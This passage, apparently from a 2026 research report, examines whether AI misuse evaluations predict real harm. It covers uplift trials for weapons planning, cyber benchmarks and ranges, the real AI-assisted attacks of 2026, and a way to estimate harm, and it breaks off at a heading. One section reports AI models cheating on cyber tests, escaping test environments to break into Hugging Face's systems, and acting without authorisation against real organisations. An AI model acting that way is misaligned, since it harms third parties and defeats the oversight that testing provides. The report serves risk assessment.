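For three of the scenarios, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the subject. The nuclear scenario had no minimum. The researchers excluded complete beginners from the other three because they thought beginners could not act on a model's advice. They excluded people with more training because they assumed these people could plan an attack without help. The study therefore covers a narrow range of skill, and its results do not show how much a model would help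 a trained scientist.

Each participant received a weapon, a target, a budget and a one-page profile of the attacker they were to imagine. In three scenarios, the attacker worked alone with $7,500 and aimed to harm at least 100 people. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 tried to obtain and move nuclear material. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

| Group | Day 1 (six hours) | Day 2 (four hours) |
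|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan without the model | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan without the model | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the model's effect on writing a plan from scratch. The researchers estimated it by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with all the day 1 plans that people wrote without the model. Revisionist uplift is the model's effect on improving an existing plan. They estimated it by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

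Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the estimated revisionist uplift may have come from the extra time. People usually improve a document when they spend four more hours on it. A group that revised its plans using only the internet would have shown how much of the gain was due to time.

Sixty-seven specialists reviewed the plans. At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan, and more reviewers joined when the scores were far apart. The operational experts had studied violent groups or worked against them in the military, intelligence or police. Technical experts rated each stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, while operational experts estimated the chances that the attacker would succeed at that stage and that security forces would step in. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. Before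 the review, staff removed remarks that would reveal that a model had been used.

Amazon's central criterion is "material uplift", which requires at least one measure to improve in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and equal at least 10% of the measure's range (for example, 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%).

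Amazon also set three supporting criteria. At least 10% of the model's instruction had to reach expert level, and the model had to give interactive scientific instruction in at least 70% of cases. The model met both criteria in all four domains. The third, reliability, compares the experts' average estimates of success with how often past plotters succeeded. For each estimate, Amazon used the lower of the technical and operational experts' averages.

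| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not applicable |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as slightly above the threshold and attribute it mainly to technical improvements in plans written from scratch. One measure also improved enough when people revised their plans, but they do not name it.

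Amazon then updated its content filters and trained the model on examples that targeted the help it had given. When retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest was done with those protections working, so it does not show what a user who got around them could obtain.

### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

The chemical results seem contradictory. Specialists rated 69% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level for instruction, meaning comparable to teaching by someone with a PhD and experience explaining the subject to beginners. Yet the model gave no material uplift over the internet.

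The 69% is an absolute result, because the researchers did not rate the other group's plans in the same way. Measuring material uplift requires a comparison with what people could do without the model. A model can teach chemistry very well and still add little if the internet already offers good instruction.

The share of expert-level ratings predicted material uplift poorly. Specialists gave almost the same share in the radiological domain (68%), but there the model did give material uplift.

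The internet may explain only part of the chemical result. Participants may also have received good instruction and failed to use it, as many users did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues say in one passage that the expert-level rating applied to plans, and in another that it applied to conversations with the model. If it applied to conversations, participants could have left much of the model's help out of their plans.

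The scoring instructions could also have hidden some uplift. The researchers told reviewers not to penalise a brief plan if they were fairly sure its writer could have added the details with more time. This stopped a model from raising scores just by making plans longer, but it may also have given people without the model credit for details they did not know. Rating how much expert-level instruction each group's plans contained would have helped to separate these effects.

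A model can also have some effect in a trial that finds "no material uplift". Chemical plans improved on some operational measures when people revised them with the model, and the improvement came close to the threshold. No one revised plans without the model, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement the model caused.

### What the decision rule can miss

Amazon's rule makes false alarms rare by requiring several conditions to be met at once. Suppose a model has no effect, and each of two independent comparisons has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The chance that both wrongly find one is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the rule also makes real effects easier to miss. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that both detect it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

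The minimum size of 10% makes detection harder still. Suppose the model's true effect on some measure is exactly 10% of the range, both on new plans and on revised ones. Each estimate will then fall below 10% about half the time by chance. If the estimates were independent, both would reach 10% only a quarter of the time. But the crossover group's day 1 plans appear in both comparisons, so if that group happened to do badly on day 1, both estimates would be larger. The chance that both reach 10% is therefore probably between 25% and 50%, even before the test of statistical significance.

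The correction for multiple tests also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose researchers test 20 measures with groups the size of those in Amazon's chemical comparison, which had 45 people with the model and 92 without. If the model raises scores by half a standard deviation, an uncorrected test of one measure would detect the effect about 78% of the time. The correction lowers the P value threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 and the chance of detection to about 39%. Because a significant result on one measure is enough, a model that helps with many parts of a plan has more chances to be detected than one that helps a great deal with a single difficult step.

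Requiring both kinds of uplift is also hard to justify because an attacker needs only one. Gupta and colleagues argue that creating and revising a plan are different abilities, and they found that the effects on the two went in opposite directions in at least one domain. Under the rule, a model could greatly improve plans that people write from scratch and still not count as giving "material uplift" because it does little for existing plans.

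These choices are reasonable for showing that a model gives uplift but less suitable for ruling out danger, where the most useful figure is the largest effect consistent with the data. An estimated gain of 6 points with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 13 would fail Amazon's test, but the true gain could still exceed the 10 points that Amazon considers important.

Gupta and colleagues report that biology showed the least concerning uplift of the four domains, so the biological result does not depend only on the rule. This result is also much stronger evidence than the early trials provided, since 49 people wrote plans with the model and 90 wrote them without it. But it applies to one company's model and to people with little training.

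### What plan scores leave out

Nobody carries out the plans, so no one learns which would have worked. In Active Site's laboratory trial, many people with a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed at the task. Amazon's reviewers had to judge much longer and harder projects from written plans.

The experts' estimates varied greatly with their expertise. For the biological plans, technical experts' estimates of the chance of delivering the weapon averaged 7%, while operational experts' averaged 25%. For mass casualties, the averages were 2.6% and 19.6%. Amazon used the technical experts' figures, which were below both thresholds. The operational experts' figures would have exceeded the 4% threshold for mass casualties and fallen about one point short of the 26% threshold for delivery.

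The estimates also fit poorly with past events. On average, the technical experts gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every successful release would harm at least 100 people. In the historical database that Amazon used, attackers used an agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots, and 11 of those 214, about one in 20, caused at least 100 casualties. Part of the difference may be that all of Amazon's participants aimed for 100 casualties, while many real plotters may have aimed for fewer. Still, the experts' percentages are probably more useful for comparing plans than as probabilities.

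Even the historical thresholds are based on very few events in some domains. The radiological delivery threshold of 7% comes from three uses in 42 plots. No radiological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so Amazon based the 2% casualty threshold on a single case with 50. The domain's pass on reliability therefore depends on both the quality of the plans and how rare such attacks have been.

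Participants also had no intention of carrying out an attack. They worked for six or ten hours, with a facilitator to keep them on course, and did not have to choose a weapon or a target. A real attacker might work for months but might also choose badly, lose interest or become afraid of getting caught.

The people who seek dangerous help from models may not resemble the attackers in these scenarios. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic associated the cases with research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" and stressed that intent is hard to determine. It did not consider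 them evidence of an imminent biological threat. Amazon's trial, which used lone-attacker scenarios and participants without degrees, was not designed to measure what such researchers would gain.

### Trials with scientists in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety, still include some human trials and exercises. Many of Anthropic's now involve trained scientists, because the company already treats its recent models as reaching CB-1, the level at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The open question is whether a model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons that could cause far greater harm.

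In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise each had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
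| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But no one wrote a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two critical failures. Reducing the number of failures from 6.6 to 4.3 improves the score without producing a protocol that would work, so better scores in such a trial need not mean a greater chance of success. With a later model, a small further improvement could remove the last few failures and result in a working protocol.

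The trend from older to newer models is also uncertain. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because they had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours. The model alone did about as well as people using it, so these biologists seem to have added little.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. They also noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Separately, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts probe the model. The experts' median uplift rating was 2 out of 4, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and none of them gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded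 that Mythos Preview did not reach the CB-2 threshold.

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 also did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* likewise states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. If these assessments are right, Amazon's study missed an important group by leaving out skilled people.

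In September, Anthropic tested whether generalists using Mythos 5.1 could match specialists. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the three generalist teams outscored one specialist team on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists' remaining advantage was in noticing small technical problems and suggesting alternatives. The trial had only five teams and a defensive task, so it is weak evidence about weapons, but it suggests that the model can replace some specialist knowledge.

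Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 because it had few new ideas, judged options poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the conclusion but criticises how much it depends on a few experts' opinions. Only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One gave it a 0, while the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

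Anthropic ran larger exercises for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Saving 13 of those days would matter little to an attacker with months to spare if the plan was still not feasible. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision.

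In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 said so. Seven of nine had said much the same about the task for Mythos 5.1. These statements are a poor substitute for a comparison group. In Active Site's trial, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, yet their results differed little from those of people with models.

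*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a different exercise, in which OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to seek ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker with no specialist knowledge in the early stages of looking for ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at combining known biological concepts into new threats. Because the prompts were deliberately simple, this result gives little reassurance about attackers who know what to ask. It is also weak evidence about known threats, for which OpenAI was already taking precautions with earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

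## Do cyber evaluations match what attackers go on to do?

Cyberattacks are the best place to compare misuse evaluations with later events, because people break into computer systems every day, while nobody carries out the weapons plans that specialists score in trials. Success is also easy to verify, because a program either crashes or keeps running, and testers can hide text that a model can read only by breaking in. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that cyberattacks take place entirely online and that developers train models heavily on skills that are easy to check, such as coding. A model can therefore do much more of a cyberattack by itself than of a biological attack.

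Real attacks also leave traces, such as server logs, stolen data and reports to the authorities. Researchers can count some of these each month and compare the counts with what models could do in tests at the time.

### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

Most cyber evaluations are of three types. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, an isolated puzzle in which the model has to find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve hidden text. AISI's puzzles range from tasks for technical people with little security knowledge to tasks for specialists with ten or more years' experience.

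In other tests, the model gets a description of a known flaw in real software and must write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. These benchmarks define success differently, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of about fifteen cyber benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI. CyberGym has 1,507 old flaws and counts crashing the program as a success. ExploitBench has 41, all in one component of a web browser, and gives credit for up to 16 levels of control, the highest being the ability to run any code the attacker likes. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and requires that highest level, but with the software's standard protections switched off. Its designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow such control, so a model that scores 65% may have exploited every flaw it could.

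A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps into an attack. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

All three types are easier than an attack on a well-defended network in some respects.

| | Puzzle | Known flaw | AISI's simulated networks | Defended real network |
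|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a way in? | Yes, by design | A real flaw, described in advance | Yes, and the model starts inside | The attacker does not know |
| Monitoring | None | None | None | Alerts, and staff who respond |
| Cost of noisy attempts | None | None | None | The attacker may lose access |
| Consequences of failure | A lower score | A lower score | A lower score | Possible exposure or arrest |

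AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges. Separately, it had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform that had the same detection systems as the live version. Every model found problems worth fixing.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets its answer by an unintended route may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, which would make its score too high. But finding unintended routes is also much of what an attacker does, so evaluators can't simply discard these runs as irrelevant to risk.

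### The UK institute's results

AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its May follow-up *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with its US counterpart, CAISI.

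| Model | Attempts that completed the attack | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3, open weights (July) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US closed models (by August) | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

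Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would still appear more than a third of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Kimi K3's single success and the best model's seven, since equally good models would differ by that much only about 2% of the time.

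Mythos Preview's first version completed 220 steps over ten attempts, 96 of them in its three full successes. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, which is more than Opus 4.6 averaged.

AISI concluded from the first test that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The first version failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version completed this range in 3 of 10 attempts.

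The budget was generous, but scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. It was also affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one such attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the last two, both open-weight models, did not get as far.

The isolated puzzles had become less useful by this point. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to AISI figures quoted in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the puzzles hardly distinguished the two models. AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate how fast the length of task that models can complete is growing. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both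 trends, but nobody can say by how much, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also exploited every flaw in a set of 405 blockchain programs that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software.

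Critics suspected that claims about Mythos Preview were exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several benchmarks and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was in fact close to GPT-5.5 in capability, and several of the benchmarks were so nearly solved that a better model could not score much higher.

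Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so the index supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frontier capabilities as still on trend. The disagreement may partly reflect where the trend line starts, because AISI's estimates had already sped up before Mythos Preview appeared.

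The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI could not tell whether the increase came from a much better model or from more spending on searches, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The organisations might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on searching with an older model.

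Software that earlier AI tools had already searched is a better test. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model may be as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that its predecessors were already very good. Its practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

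A trial on working code supports this view. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine UK public bodies used leading models to search the government's published code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some findings were critical, but other protections already covered some of the weaknesses, and the centre found no evidence that any had been exploited. The teams thought the choice of model mattered less than how they organised the search. Riegler and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which researchers used an open-weight model with a self-improving scaffold, running on 192 specialised processors for a week, to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. Restricting one model therefore does not keep a well-funded attacker from finding such flaws.

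These results suggested that attackers who obtained such models would exploit flaws faster and might use more flaws that nobody else knew about. Epoch AI expected that if these abilities became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

### What attackers did in autumn 2026

In late 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that attackers were using autonomous penetration-testing tools, scaffolds built to help defenders test their own systems. Several of these tools, including Artex, had become free to download that year. Some of the attackers broke into organisations or disrupted their services.

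The attackers used mundane weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, that had built up over years of neglect, rather than new flaws or known ones that the victims had failed to fix. The NCSC said that AI had changed the speed of simple attacks. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that AI had also made them cheaper to sustain, and that attackers ran the tools on inexpensive open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers.

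On 5 December, the FBI publicly warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but gave no figure.

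Press reports connect the warning with breaches of US government systems, including an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that officials suspect hackers linked to China used Artex in these breaches. US agencies have not confirmed this publicly, and China denies it. If the suspicion is correct, a free tool helped attackers get into better-protected organisations than AISI's tests covered. The press reports do not say how well defended these systems were, or how much skilled people contributed.

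### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

By mid-November 2026, organisations that catalogue software flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a US security company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted research. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%.

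A steady share sounds reassuring, but the total has doubled:

- 2026: 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 exploited flaws.
- 2025: 1.4% of fewer than 50,000 is fewer than 700.

The number of exploited flaws therefore also roughly doubled. VulnCheck added 1,363 exploited flaws to its own list in 2026, which is consistent with the first figure. Some of these flaws may date from earlier years, so the match is approximate. Attackers will also later exploit some of the flaws recorded this autumn, which would raise the 2026 share.

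Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. The share exploited was only 0.23%. VulnCheck also found a large increase, but its total is almost ten times Google's, so the companies must differ in what they can see or what they count as exploitation.

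Neither count shows how many attacks took place, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one organisation or ten thousand. VulnCheck also runs decoy systems that record attempted attacks. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that recorded attempts to steal passwords and keys through software flaws rose from about 17,000 in July to 99,000 in October. One flaw accounted for 68,000 of October's attempts, so a single popular target can account for most of an increase.

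Counts of published exploits are even harder to interpret. By mid-August, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, 87% of its total for 2025. But Peterson (2026) says in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits had become common, and that VulnCheck most often rejected published projects because they contained no exploit.

### Delay, and whether AI was the cause

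AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so open-weight models of similar ability might be expected between August and November. The NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September, which is within that period. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release its weights by late July, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview first did so.

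But the attackers did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview to guess weak passwords. Models had probably been able to do that for some time, and the change in 2026 may have been the arrival of free scaffolds that anyone could run. If so, the delay was the time it took someone to package an existing ability for others, and a benchmark of new models could not have shown when it would end. Kimi K3 also remained well behind the leaders. On ExploitBench it never gained full control of a program, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

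The doubling of exploited flaws also does not prove that attackers used AI. When defenders' AI tools find more flaws and the details become public, attackers have more flaws to choose from, even if they work as before. Google's researchers describe a flaw in a remote-access product that a defensive AI agent had found. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. These attackers may not have used AI themselves.

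Attackers' capacity still seems to have grown, because the share of flaws they exploited didn't halve when the total doubled, as it would have if they could handle only a fixed number a year. They could have kept up by using AI to turn published details into working exploits, which Google's researchers consider possible, but they could also have hired more people or found the new flaws easier to exploit. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

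Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. VulnCheck's median delay between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Some of this fall could be a statistical effect, because a surge of new flaws lowers the average age of those available to attackers, which can lower the median delay even if nobody works faster. Individual cases are more persuasive. After VulnCheck published flaws in a refrigeration controller, its decoys recorded the first attempt to exploit one of them 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's database. But an attempt this fast doesn't require AI, since ordinary automated scanners are fast too.

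### When models under test entered real systems

Some of the most direct evidence about real targets came from accidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS says other developers' models have since been found escaping cyber evaluations too. AISI disclosed that agents in its cyber testing had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

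No tester had planted an attack path in Hugging Face's live systems. The incident is therefore a counterexample, from one real company, to the objection that success on simulated networks might depend entirely on their artificial design.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about human misusers. The models had a developer's computing resources, and they were trying to cheat on a test rather than help a criminal. Nobody had to find a capable model, get past its safeguards or decide to risk prison. The incidents also came to light because things went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often models would succeed if someone directed them at a random sample of companies.

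### What the records leave out

Investigators usually have to infer that an attacker used AI. The FBI's warning listed 102 internet addresses and a set of digital "fingerprints" left by Artex (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Matching these traces works for attackers who download the tool and use it unchanged. Attackers who write their own scaffold or alter an existing one are likely to be more skilled, and they may leave nothing to match.

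Better detection can also raise the number of recorded attacks when the actual number has not changed. Suppose there are 1,000 AI-assisted break-ins a month and investigators recognise AI's part in 5% of them, so they record 50 cases. If a new fingerprint lets them recognise 15%, they record 150. Better detection could explain some of the reported rise since September, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the NCSC also describes changes in how the attacks work.

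AI developers have better evidence in one respect, because they can read what users asked their models to do. Their threat reports describe accounts they have caught misusing those models. But a developer may never learn whether an attack worked, and it sees only its own service. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer. When someone uses a stolen key or an illegal reseller, the activity appears under another customer's name. VulnCheck's decoys first recorded attempts to steal keys for AI services in May 2026 and had logged 1,756 by November. Threat reports are therefore likely to miss much of the activity that the NCSC described.

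Developers also choose which cases to publish. A report of ten disrupted accounts could mean that misuse is rare, that monitoring is poor or that the company picked ten interesting examples. Public databases of AI incidents have a similar problem, because they depend on victims, journalists and companies to report cases. Businesses often prefer not to disclose a breach, and many never discover one.

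The largest gap in the evidence is the number of attempts criminals make. AISI knows that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but nobody has the equivalent figure for criminals. Fifty known break-ins could come from 100 attempts or from 50,000. VulnCheck's decoys record attempts, but not whether they involved AI. The FBI and the NCSC can identify some attacks that used AI, but they have not published how many other AI-assisted attacks failed.

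Even a complete list would not show how much AI had added. An attacker who used Artex to find a weak password in a few minutes might have found it in a day with older software.

Official incident totals cannot yet supply the missing evidence. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* reports that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives only 80 for the following year, even though AI was improving rapidly. That drop is hard to reconcile with The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), which reports the head of the NCSC saying in April 2026 that there were still about four such incidents a week, or more than 200 a year. The NCSC may have changed its definition.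 Whatever the reason, the two years' totals cannot safely be compared, and the second year ended on 31 August, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### Which predictions held

Capability test results matched later attacks on weak targets. AISI said in April that a model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, and by the autumn attackers were using largely automated tools to break into organisations with basic security failings. The match is loose because AISI's ranges begin after someone has gained access, while many of the real attacks consisted of gaining it. There is still no public test result for well-defended networks to compare with real attacks, and the suspected use of Artex against US agencies remains unconfirmed.

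Predictions about the speed of attacks were the most accurate. The NCSC and the FBI both describe faster attacks, and figures from VulnCheck and Google are consistent with this, although AI is not the only possible explanation.

Anyone who read the leading models' results as a forecast would have been misled about how novel attacks would be. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws, but the attackers in the NCSC's report used old weaknesses. Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available, rose only from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes a security researcher, Steve Povolny, who suggests that AI may not yet be good enough to find important zero-days, or that states and brokers may be finding many and keeping them secret. He thinks the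 second explanation is less likely. Mythos Preview's test results count against the first, at least for the best models. A third possibility is that most attackers did not have those models and did not need them because so many passwords were weak.

The NCSC came closer with a 2025 forecast based on expert judgement. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by 2027 through improvements to existing techniques rather than new ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It also expected all but the most capable states to adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own. Both predictions fit what the NCSC reported in late 2026. The forecasters had considered what attackers need and can easily get, which a capability test leaves out.

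Nobody can yet check predictions about harm, because the evaluations did not forecast numbers of victims or financial losses, and the reports from the autumn give neither. The NCSC puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, but does not say how much of it involves AI. Its next annual figures will be the first to cover the period since September, but they will help to check such predictions only if the NCSC counts incidents the same way two years in a row.

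## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of harm?

Suppose a trial shows that a model doubles novices' success at one step of an attack. To estimate how much harm this would add, we also need to know how many people will try, how likely they are to complete the other steps, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Risk analysts multiply these quantities together:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that all steps succeed × damage per success

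Researchers estimate the harm once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it. The difference is the harm they expect the model to add.

### An invented example

If an attack has six independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If AI raises the chance at two of the steps to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.5^4 × 0.8^2, or 4%.

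Suppose also that people make 50 attempts a year and that each success causes $10 million of damage.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 1.6% | $7.8 million |
| AI helps with two steps | 50 | 4% | $20 million |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 100 | 4% | $40 million |

A trial could detect the improvement at the two steps, but not the extra attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part. In this example, the extra attempts matter almost as much as the improvement. The last row may be too high, since people who try only because AI makes it easier are probably less able than the others. If the 50 newcomers each had a 2% chance, the expected harm would be $30 million.

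The benefit of improving a step depends on how hard it was before. Raising the step's chance of success from 5% to 50% multiplies the overall chance by 10, while raising it from 50% to 80% multiplies the overall chance by 1.6, and from 90% to 100% by about 1.1.

Expected harm can be small even when AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by a large factor. Suppose the attack has a seventh step with a 1% chance of success, and AI does not help with it. AI still multiplies the overall chance by about 2.6, but the expected harm in the second row falls from $20 million to $200,000.

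### When the steps are not independent

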